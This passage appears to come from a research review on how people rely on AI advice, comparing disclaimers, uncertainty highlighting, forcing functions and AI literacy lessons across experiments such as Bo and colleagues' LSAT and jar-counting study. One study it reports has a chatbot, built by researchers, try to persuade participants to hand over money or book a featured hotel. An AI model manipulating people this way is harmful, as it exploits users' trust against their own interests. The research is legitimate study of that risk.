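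*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which forcing functions failed to counteract a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that forcing functions can worsen overreliance in some settings and mentions physicians' fatigue from too many alerts. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most of the evidence comes from single sessions. People who tolerate a 30-second wait for a dozen meals may not tolerate it every working day.

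### Effort and what it is spent on

Vasconcelos and colleagues regard forcing functions as a way to change how much extra time and effort it takes to check advice. With a compulsory wait, a user can no longer save time by accepting the answer immediately. If she must answer first, she has already done much of the work when the advice arrives, and comparing the two answers takes little more. Neither method guarantees that she will think, because she can look at her phone during the wait or enter a careless first answer.

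As with explanations, the effort helps only if it can reveal the error. In the meal experiment, a user who looked closely could find an ingredient missing from the AI's list. The physicians had listened and judged, but the AI gave no reasons they could test. When they disagreed with it, they had only their own judgment to set against a system they believed was 96% accurate.

An AI can also respond to the user's reasoning instead of asking her to evaluate its own. An experiment by Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), described on Microsoft's website, compared an AI that built on people's own reasons for an investment decision with one that made recommendations. The AI that built on people's reasons fitted better into their decision-making. This approach gives the user a reason to think other than getting past an obstacle, but it may not help her catch more errors.

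When a user has to judge the AI's advice, a good question is one she would answer differently if the advice were wrong. Asking what a plan assumes can meet this test, because a faulty plan may assume something false. Asking what would happen if a step failed is often unhelpful, because the answer can be the same for a sound plan and a faulty one. In the meal experiment, a useful question would have been whether anything on the plate was missing from the AI's list. The forcing functions gave people time to think of that question but did not include it. To write such a question, a designer needs to know how the AI tends to fail.

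## Three interventions compared on two tasks

When two experiments on AI advice produce different results, the cause may be the intervention, the task or the participants. Bo and colleagues removed some of this uncertainty by testing three interventions in one experiment, in which every participant did the same two very different tasks. They preregistered their design and planned analysis before collecting data.

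### Logic questions and jars

The 400 participants, all online workers in the US, answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated from photos the number of chickpeas in one jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). They answered each question alone, then saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's and answered again. The advice came from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers picked good or bad advice at random for each question, so some people got mostly good advice and others mostly bad.

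One LSAT question presents an argument that a theory about exploding stars must be wrong. The theory predicts that a supernova seen in 1987 left a neutron star behind, but astronomers have searched for it with very sensitive instruments and found nothing. Participants had to choose which of five facts would most strengthen this argument. The right answer is that such instruments have detected neutron stars much farther away. One piece of wrong advice was to choose the fact that this was the first supernova scientists had observed in progress, on the grounds that such a good view made the missing star stronger evidence against the theory.

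For the jars, the advice ranged from far too low to far too high. It counted as good if it was closer to the true number than the participant's first guess.

Each participant saw the advice in one of four forms, with about 100 people in each group:

- The control group saw GPT-4o's answer and its explanation.
- The disclaimer group saw the same advice, followed by a message that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
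- The highlighting group saw the advice with uncertain words shaded, in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if it was between 37% and 61%.
- The implicit-answer group had to work out what GPT-4o recommended. The LSAT advice argued for an option without stating it, and the jar advice left out the final calculation.

### Results on the logic questions

| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
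|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Gap between right and wrong advice followed | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers led people to reject wrong advice more often. These groups also followed right advice less often, although those drops could have been due to chance. Only the disclaimer group did better than the control group on both rates, and only its ratio was significantly higher. Bo and colleagues conclude that a fixed reminder can improve reliance more than specialised methods.

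The evidence for this is thin. Neither of the disclaimer group's two rates differed significantly from the control group's, and the p-value for its ratio was 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The published p-values also appear to be one-sided, because the comparison between two identical rates of 80% has a p-value of 0.5, and a two-sided test would give about 1. For the disclaimer group's ratio, a two-sided test would give roughly 0.08.

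The researchers compared 12 ratios with the control group's, three on the LSAT and nine on the jars, and only this one differed significantly. If no intervention had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%. The tests overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, but it is not small. The implicit-answer group's ratio was also nearly as high as the disclaimer group's. With only two LSAT questions, either result could depend on the particular questions.

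None of the interventions measurably changed how many LSAT answers were right. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's.

General caution would do more harm with a better AI. If the AI were right in nine out of ten disagreements and people responded as they did here, highlighting would lose users about 13 right answers per hundred disagreements and gain them at most two. The gain would be small because wrong advice would be rare and a user who rejects it is right only if her own answer was. Implicit answers would lose users about seven right answers and also gain them at most two, while the disclaimer would add about five right answers.

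Highlighting also had a different effect here than in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, where shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Both displays used the model's word probabilities, so this kind of marking does not reliably raise or lower agreement.

### Results on the jars

Bo and colleagues tried three thresholds for the weight of advice that counts as reliance: above 0.01, above 0.5 and above 0.99. Someone who moves a twentieth of the way to the AI's estimate counts as relying on the AI only under the first threshold, while someone who moves three-quarters of the way does so under the first two.

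| Weight of advice that counts as reliance | Measure | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | Good advice followed | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| | Bad advice rejected | 15% | 22% | 23% | 43% |
| | Ratio | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Above 0.5 | Good advice followed | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| | Bad advice rejected | 39% | 47% | 42% | 55% |
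| | Ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Above 0.99 | Good advice followed | 47% | 39% | 30% | 34% |
| | Bad advice rejected | 68% | 79% | 77% | 67% |
| | Ratio | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

No intervention measurably improved the ratio at any threshold, but their apparent effects depend on the threshold. By the loosest definition, people with highlighting followed good advice about as often as the control group. By the strictest, they followed it 30% of the time, compared with 47% for the control group. Highlighting therefore did not stop people from using good advice, but it made them less willing to adopt it completely. Implicit answers made people much more likely to ignore bad advice altogether, but no less likely to adopt it in full.

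The strictest definition can also misclassify people who accept the advice but round it. Someone who first guesses 400, sees advice of 887 and answers 880 has a weight of advice of 0.986, so she counts as having rejected the advice.

The disclaimer's ratio of 1.91 at the strictest threshold is the highest in the experiment, but it mostly reflects participants' caution. The disclaimer group adopted less good advice and less bad advice than the control group, and the gap between the two rates was 18 points, compared with 15 in the control group. On the LSAT questions, the gap was 27 points in the disclaimer group and 10 in the control group.

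Implicit answers are the clearest example of an intervention that seemed to help on one task and harm on the other. On the LSAT, people followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 10 points without implicit answers and by 21 points with them. On the jars, at the middle threshold, implicit answers reduced this gap from 19 points to zero. A designer's decision to adopt them might therefore depend on the task chosen for testing. But neither change in the ratio was statistically significant, so the contrast needs repeating with more questions.

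The evidence that the disclaimer worked differently on the two tasks is weaker than the headline result suggests. On the jar task, the disclaimer group's ratio was higher than the control group's at all three thresholds, but the differences were not clear enough to establish an effect. The researchers analysed the tasks separately, so their results do not show that the disclaimer's effect differed between tasks.

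### Was effort the reason?

Bo and colleagues explain the results with Vasconcelos and colleagues' idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. On this account, the disclaimer added just enough friction on the LSAT questions to interrupt people's habit of relying on the advice, while doing the missing calculation on the jars took more effort than the advice seemed to be worth.

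The jar results partly fit. People with implicit answers completely ignored 33% of the good advice, compared with 9% in the control group. They also had little reason to do the calculation, since the maximum bonus was 26 cents for eight answers, or about three cents per right answer. But relative to the time they spent on their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did, so many must have tried to use it. Some may have got the calculation wrong and tried to follow the result, which would explain why their weights of advice were more often below 0 or above 1.

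The "just enough friction" account fits the disclaimer less well. The disclaimer required no action, and people who saw it did not spend measurably more time on the advice, so if it improved their judgment, it did so without much extra checking. The account is also hard to test unless researchers measure the effort each intervention requires, which Bo and colleagues suggest as future work.

A different explanation is that errors were easier to find on the LSAT questions, because everything needed to check the advice was on the page. A participant could reread the argument about the supernova and ask whether watching the explosion in progress shows that the instruments could have detected a neutron star. The jar advice depended on guesses about the jar's size. One version assumed a chickpea jar 10 cm high and 6 cm wide and arrived at 544 chickpeas. Another assumed 12 cm and 7 cm and arrived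 at 887. Participants could not easily tell from the photos which was closer.

Both versions of the chickpea advice left out the air between the chickpeas, an error a careful reader could catch. The jellybean advice accounted for air by assuming that the beans filled only 65% of the jar. The same correction would have lowered the chickpea estimates to about 350 and 580, much closer to the true 403. A reminder to verify the advice did not direct readers to this step.

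The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because the two tasks differed in several ways. For example, the jar advice was longer, and it let people compromise between their own answer and the AI's.

### Confidence after right and wrong decisions

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about whether to follow GPT-4o than when they made the right one. Bo and colleagues take this as a sign of poor calibration.

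Part of the difference may come from grouping decisions by whether they were right or wrong. People tended to gain more confidence when they switched to the AI's answer, and wrong decisions probably included more switches. The researchers excluded cases where a person's first answer and the AI's advice were both right, so wrong advice made up a larger share of the remaining disagreements. If that share was 60%, then at the control group's rates, 71% of wrong decisions would be switches to the AI's answer, compared with 50% of right decisions. Confidence would then rise more after wrong decisions even if people gained as much confidence from switching to a right answer as to a wrong one.

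A fairer comparison includes only people who switched their answers to follow the advice. Among them, only the disclaimer group gained significantly less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice. The other groups showed no measurable difference, so their increased confidence did not indicate whether they had been right to switch.

Participants rated the advice as less helpful with each of the three interventions than without any. Highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate and made participants feel less confident, although the wording was the same as in the control group.

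### Disclaimers in other experiments

Disclaimers are easy to add, and some models write their own. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that 11% of 35,055 answers about mental health, from 41 models, included a notice that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Later papers disagree about what Bo and colleagues' results mean for such messages. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that simple disclaimers can be effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review, cites it as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The second reading fits the results poorly, because the disclaimer's clearest effects were on behaviour. It improved the LSAT ratio and lowered the average weight of advice on the jars task.

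The review's wider conclusion, that general warnings have weak and mixed effects, is better supported. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a nearly identical message with 199 students in a university database course, who completed an assignment with access to a chatbot tutor. The tutor handled the first question badly, and students' scores fell after they consulted it, by an average of 0.05 marks out of 1 with the disclaimer and 0.14 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the advice was mostly unhelpful, the result cannot show whether the disclaimer would also have made students reject good advice.

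Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found that a warning had no effect among 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses, saw an argument for the other one attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. They switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The researchers suggest that the students already trusted the AI so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. Because each case was written to fit both diagnoses, the experiment could measure how often students took the advice but not how well they judged it.

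Warnings had more effect when the AI's mistakes were easy to see. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI with a consistent bias gave them advice. Telling people that it was wrong 20% of the time reduced their acceptance of its mistakes more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. Even with a warning, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who had no AI.

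Wording may matter too. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), users disliked "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct instructions such as "verify results", which are closer to Bo and colleagues' message. But people may prefer a message without acting on it. In three experiments in *Always Check Important Information!*, the type of disclaimer did not affect how people judged AI-written text.

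*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with more detailed explanations of the risks of using chatbots for health information. Among 500 people, the detailed explanations lowered trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The study did not test whether the explanations improved people's decisions.

Participants in the LSAT, database and diagnosis experiments all answered alone first. This is itself a cognitive forcing function, so even the groups without a disclaimer had an intervention. A reminder to verify may have less effect on a chatbot user who has no answer of her own to compare with the AI's. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that paying for both answers may also have affected their results, because participants could improve their chance of a bonus by giving a different answer each time. No participant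 saw the disclaimer more than four times, whereas a regular chatbot user might see it every day and soon stop reading it.

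## Teaching users about AI and its errors

Disclaimers accompany the AI's advice, while lessons and tutorials come earlier, and their designers hope that people will apply what they learn to whatever AI they use next. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives two reasons for such teaching. People are often unaware of how a language model's output can be flawed, and a benchmark score of 85% gives everyday users little idea of what to expect.

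Some early laboratory lessons reduced overreliance on AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, describe two experiments by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin. In the earlier one, a brief session taught people that a machine learning model may do worse on data unlike the data it was built from, and they then overrelied on it less when it faced such data. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), lessons about machine learning reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task, but did not change how weaker performers relied on the model. The weaker performers may have had no better answer when they doubted the model's.

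### A four-minute text and a two-hour workshop

Two later studies tested lessons about chatbots in schools, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a short text to Estonian students in their last year of school. The students read about how ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, how to write a clear prompt, and where ChatGPT goes wrong. They saw screenshots of its mistakes, including one on a puzzle from the same mathematics competition as the test questions. The text ended with tips to ask several times, ask for the reasoning, and verify facts elsewhere. A control group read only a general introduction to ChatGPT.

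Each student then saw eight puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and decided whether to use that answer. Some of the errors were obvious. On a puzzle about a faulty scale, for example, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop in a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then practised in small groups. They received a goal and a ready-made prompt and predicted whether the prompt would work. They then tried it, judged the answer and, if necessary, revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

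Two days later, they used a chatbot to help them solve science problems unlike the workshop exercises. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers confirmed that the incomplete prompts led to poor answers.

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | A text that students read in about four minutes | A two-hour workshop with group practice |
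| Students | 36, aged 18 or 19, in Estonia | 116, aged 13 to 15, in one French school |
| Assignment to groups | Random | By class timetable |
| Time between lesson and test | None | Two days |
| Task | Eight mathematics puzzles with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers | Six science problems with a working chatbot |
| What students accepted or rejected | Answers, half of them wrong | Suggested prompts, half of them poor |

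The main results were as follows.

| | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia: right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Estonia: wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Estonia: gap between the two | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |
| France: good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| France: poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| France: gap between the two | 12.5 points | 22.9 points |
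| France: asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| France: final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The Estonian students who read the lesson rejected more right answers, and a general aversion to ChatGPT fits the data well. Puppart and Aru doubt that explanation because averse students should also have rejected more wrong answers. The students' acceptance of wrong answers did fall, by 7 points, and with so few students the true change could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise.

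Extra caution hurt students' performance in this test. Students who declined ChatGPT's answer had to choose from the four other options, so anyone who declined a right answer ended up with a wrong one. When students declined a wrong answer, they chose the right one only 22 times out of 69.

Students can also be too cautious about AI in their ordinary study. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, found that they ignored correct suggestions and answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, more often than they followed incorrect ones. A lesson that only warns about AI's mistakes could make such students do worse.

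The French pupils who attended the workshop rejected many more of the poor prompts and only a few more of the good ones. The gap between the two rejection rates widened by about 10 points, roughly as much as it narrowed in Estonia, but both changes could be due to chance. The rise in follow-up questions is much clearer. The workshop pupils also revised prompts more successfully. When pupils in the control group replaced a good prompt with their own, they scored about four points out of 20 lower than when they kept it, whereas workshop pupils who replaced a good prompt scored no lower.

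### Why the results might differ

Part of the French result may come from how the researchers formed the groups. They assigned whole classes and had no measure of how good the pupils already were at science. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils in the workshop group therefore had to turn up twice to be counted, and those in the control group only once, so the pupils counted in the workshop group may have been more diligent. This could explain a one-point difference in final scores, but it is a less convincing explanation for twice as many follow-up questions.

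The most obvious difference is the length of the lesson, but short lessons don't always fail. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

A more likely explanation is that the French pupils could use what they had learned. They had practised revising prompts and asking follow-up questions, and the test let them do both. The Estonian students had only a screenshot, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT again or have it explain a doubtful step. Checking facts elsewhere is little help with a logic puzzle. They could do little with the lesson except be more suspicious, and they spent no more time on their decisions than the control group did.

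The errors in the two studies also differed. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils who had attended the workshop judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. But the poor answers came from prompts that left something out, so they tended to be generic or incomplete. Such faults may be easier to spot, since a pupil can see what is missing by comparing the answer with the problem sheet. A student has to follow the reasoning or solve the puzzle to find the error in a puzzle solution. On the Estonian test, the workshop might therefore have done no better than the text. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning students to the two lessons and giving everyone a working chatbot that is sometimes wrong.

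### When users overrate themselves

Lessons about AI, like confidence scores, only help users judge how likely the AI is to be right. To decide whether to rely on it, users must also judge how likely they are to be right themselves, and they may overestimate this.

Suppose an AI is right 67% of the time, and a user is right 45% of the time but believes she is right 75% of the time. She will keep her own answers and get 45 out of 100 right, when accepting all the AI's answers would have given her 67. This is underreliance, and it can happen even if she judges the AI's accuracy perfectly. Teaching her more about the AI's mistakes would make her underreliance worse.

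He and colleagues connect this problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate their performance because they also lack the skill to judge it. They asked 249 people to answer four-option logic questions, first alone and then with an AI's advice. After six questions, four of which the AI answered correctly, participants estimated how many of their own final answers were right.

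| First six questions | Overrated their score | Judged it correctly | Underrated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 32% | 53% | 50% |
| Right advice followed | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 27% | 41% | 67% |
| Final answers correct | 45% | 61% | 72% |

People who overrated their scores switched to the AI's answer less often, as the theory predicts. But the overrating may be a result of switching less rather than its cause. Suppose two people each estimate that they got four questions right. One accepted good advice and got four right, while the other rejected it and got two. The second person counts as overrating herself only because she rejected the advice. Overconfidence also doesn't explain why this group was the worst at keeping a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

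About half of the participants then took a tutorial. They answered four more questions with the AI's advice, which was wrong on two of them. After each question, they saw the right answer and an explanation of any mistake they had made. The others answered the same questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six final questions.

Among people who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 after the tutorial. Those who had overrated themselves answered 46% of questions correctly before the tutorial and 51% after it, a rise that could be due to chance. Among those who had underrated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that the tutorial led this second group to overestimate their ability, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to take its advice.

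A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. Many people who overrate their score on six questions were unlucky on those questions, and many who underrate it were lucky. Their luck will tend to be ordinary on the next six, so both groups' scores should move towards the average even without a tutorial. In this experiment, both groups moved towards the average of 57%.

The researchers assigned people to the tutorial at random, so comparing everyone who took it with everyone who did not avoids this problem. On the final six questions, the two groups did not differ measurably in accuracy or appropriate reliance. He and colleagues think the tutorial helped some people and harmed others, so the effects cancelled out. It may instead have had little effect on anyone's decisions.

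Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people using ChatGPT overestimated their own performance regardless of skill, and those who knew more about AI overestimated theirs the most.

### Knowing more, trusting less and spotting errors

A lesson can teach people about AI, lower their trust in it, or help them recognise its errors. It can do one of these without the others, though researchers and journalists often take one as a sign of the rest.

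*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game with 274 participants in which people play the part of a language model in training. Players choose the most likely next word, then imitate example answers, and finally pick the response that people would prefer. These steps correspond to the main stages of training a chatbot. The game took about 15 minutes, and a control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI instead.

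The players rated their own knowledge of AI at 55.2 points out of 70, higher than the control group's 51.4. Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale among the players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among people who watched the video. The two drops did not differ measurably. Without the control group, the players' drop would have looked like an effect of the game. Fan and colleagues suggest that both groups had learned about AI's limitations.

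Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or book a featured hotel. The payments were imaginary. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower after the game, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The share of people persuaded falls by less than the odds do. The request for money without a reason worked on 32% of the control group, and a 42% drop in the odds would reduce that to about 22%.

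Neither self-rated knowledge nor trust explained this effect. The game also included examples of manipulation and had players put together persuasive messages, so they may have become better at noticing persuasion without learning anything useful about how models work. Players were also less likely to give to the charity, which suggests general resistance more than better judgment. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the control group did and less to the chatbot that gave no reason, but these groups were small.

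In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) examined whether information about an AI's limits brings people's trust closer to its accuracy. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group started without seeing any example assessments. Three others first saw examples where the AI was confident, examples where it was unsure, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's assessment.

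Whether the examples showed a confident or an unsure AI made no measurable difference. Only the demonstration with altered photos had an effect. People who saw it differed from people who saw no examples in how closely their ratings of individual assessments matched the AI's performance, but only on about half of the performance measures the researchers tried. Scores on a general trust questionnaire did not reliably differ.

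Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned in the introduction. The set of 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the AI's performance, and the introduction for about 3%. Much of this difference may come from how the measure is calculated. If everyone gave the AI a trust rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, they would be right when it was correct on 70% of their cases and 20 points off when it was correct on 50%. The set of cases would then explain all the variation, even though it had not affected anyone's rating. The cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction for 5.4%.

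Participants' trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which of the AI's assessments were right. In Li and Steyvers' experiment with coloured dots, by contrast, people learned to correct a faulty confidence score when they got feedback after every round.

| | Knowledge of AI | Trust in AI | Recognising errors |
|---|---|---|---|
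| Puppart and Aru | Students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limits | Not measured | No clear fall in wrong answers accepted; more right answers rejected |
| Clerc and colleagues | Not tested | No clear change | Chatbot's answers judged more accurately; more follow-up questions after poor prompts |
| He and colleagues | Not measured | No change after the tutorial | No measurable effect overall |
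| Fan and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge higher | Fell equally in both groups | Not tested; fewer people persuaded |
| Ventura and colleagues | Not tested after the introduction | Small and inconsistent effects | Not tested |

The knowledge results in the table are self-ratings, which are a poor guide to what people can do. In the French study, pupils answered a questionnaire about AI that included how well they knew ChatGPT's limits. Their answers had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems.

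### Trained physicians and wrong advice

Much longer training also leaves people open to an AI's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested physicians who could choose whether to consult a language model. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how language models work and how to spot their errors. Each then diagnosed six cases. Half could see sound suggestions from ChatGPT, while the other half could see suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group's leading diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often.

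The newsletter concludes that training "doesn't prevent automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. Trained physicians did still make mistakes when the advice was wrong. But every physician in the trial was trained, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. The physicians with faulty suggestions were sometimes misled and also missed the good advice that the others received, and the 18.3 points combine both effects.

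*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, tested a prompt to scrutinise the AI's advice. These physicians had also all received AI training, so this trial cannot isolate the effect of training either. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) summarises research on physicians and reports that AI training helped them but that they remained vulnerable when the model erred. Training may therefore help physicians get more from good advice without protecting them from bad advice.

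### How long lessons last and how far they carry

There is little evidence on whether the effects of these lessons last. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, while the experiments with the Estonian text, the logic tutorial, the skin-lesion introduction and the training game tested people in the same session. Clerc and colleagues describe their results as short-term and call for studies of retention and of how pupils perform without a chatbot.

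Evidence on transfer to new tasks is slightly better. The French pupils applied habits from the workshop to science problems they had not practised, although the steps were much the same: judge a prompt, judge the answer and ask again. The Estonian students' task was much closer to their lesson, which had warned them about AI errors in mathematics and logic and shown them a puzzle from the same competition that AI had failed. They still accepted about half of the wrong answers, so similar subject matter was evidently not enough to make them apply the warning.

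A user who learns from an AI's mistakes may still learn the wrong lesson for her next task. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that AI systems can perform differently on unfamiliar data, so feedback from one set of cases is an unreliable guide to another. Teachers can respond by explaining an AI's strengths as well as its weaknesses, as Puppart and Aru and the logic tutorial study both recommend. But that information goes out of date. A student who learned in 2024 that chatbots fail at simple mathematics would reject more and more right answers as the models improved. The habit of checking whether a prompt contains everything the chatbot needs should stay useful for longer, if pupils keep it up after the workshop.

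## How the task changes the effect

An intervention that helps on one task may fail on another. For example, leaving out the AI's conclusion seemed to help people answer logic questions but hurt them when they estimated the contents of jars. But *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 127 papers on human-AI decisions and found little sign that researchers had considered or controlled how complex their tasks were. One team had picked its task because the field had plenty of data, and another because earlier studies had used it.

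### Picture puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes three experiments that tried similar kinds of help on two tasks. One was RAVEN, a set of picture puzzles in which the user works out the pattern in a grid and picks the missing panel from eight options. The other was LSAT logic questions. All participants were university students.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved each picture puzzle in three steps. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could revise their answer after each step. The explanation was either a few lines of text from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI.

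| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. A researcher who had measured only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanation was the step that helped. Because the explanation always came last, though, some of the added confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time.

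The other two experiments compared kinds of help between groups of 20 students. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six.

| Task and help shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Picture puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
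| LSAT, no further help | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the picture puzzles, students without an AI got 25% right, and every group with an AI got between 54% and 61%. The kind of help made no measurable difference. On the LSAT, the group given the language model's explanations clearly did better than those given any alternative, and it was the only group to beat the 60% it would have scored by accepting every AI answer.

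The researchers suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument, but that a reader has to translate it back into shapes to use it on a picture puzzle. However, the two tasks also used different AI systems. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities for the LSAT. For the puzzles, an older language model wrote the explanations and a separate image model produced the probabilities. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, while the image model tended to spread its probabilities over several options. Showing probabilities may therefore have worked poorly on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5's probabilities were uninformative. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the AI.

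In this study, expert explanations helped students on the LSAT much less than the language model's did. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where they had not improved accuracy, so it would also be wrong to conclude that explanations in general work on the LSAT.

### Known facts and forecasts

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, who reviewed the 127 papers, later varied a single task in *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2024). They asked 258 people to choose the trip that would take the least time and money, with advice from an AI that was right two times out of three. Some people planned an immediate trip using exact figures, while others planned one for two weeks later using ranges and probabilities, such as a high chance of heavy traffic at rush hour. The researchers also varied how many facts people had to weigh.

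| | Final answers correct | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | 72% | 27% | 50% |
| Forecasts | 60% | 38% | 40% |
| Four facts | 79% | 22% | 64% |
| Eight facts | 58% | 33% | 34% |
| Twelve facts | 61% | 43% | 38% |

People took more of the AI's advice when they had to forecast, although their stated trust in it did not measurably change. The researchers conclude that people relied on the AI less appropriately, but the figures fit a simpler explanation at least as well, that people accepted more advice whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rose by 11 points and rejection of wrong advice fell by 10, though that fall could be due to chance. Accuracy also fell, but forecasting is harder, so people's own answers were probably worse too.

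The results by number of facts give better evidence of worse judgment. When the number of facts rose from four to eight, acceptance of right advice rose by 11 points, but rejection of wrong advice fell by 30. These rates are rough, though, because each person saw only one wrong recommendation.

With twelve facts, forecasting made people more accurate in their disagreements with the AI, whereas on simpler trips it had made them less accurate. The researchers suspect that people found this version so difficult that they left the decision to the AI. The AI was usually right, so deferring to it would have improved their accuracy.

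### What hundreds of experiments show together

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, they converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

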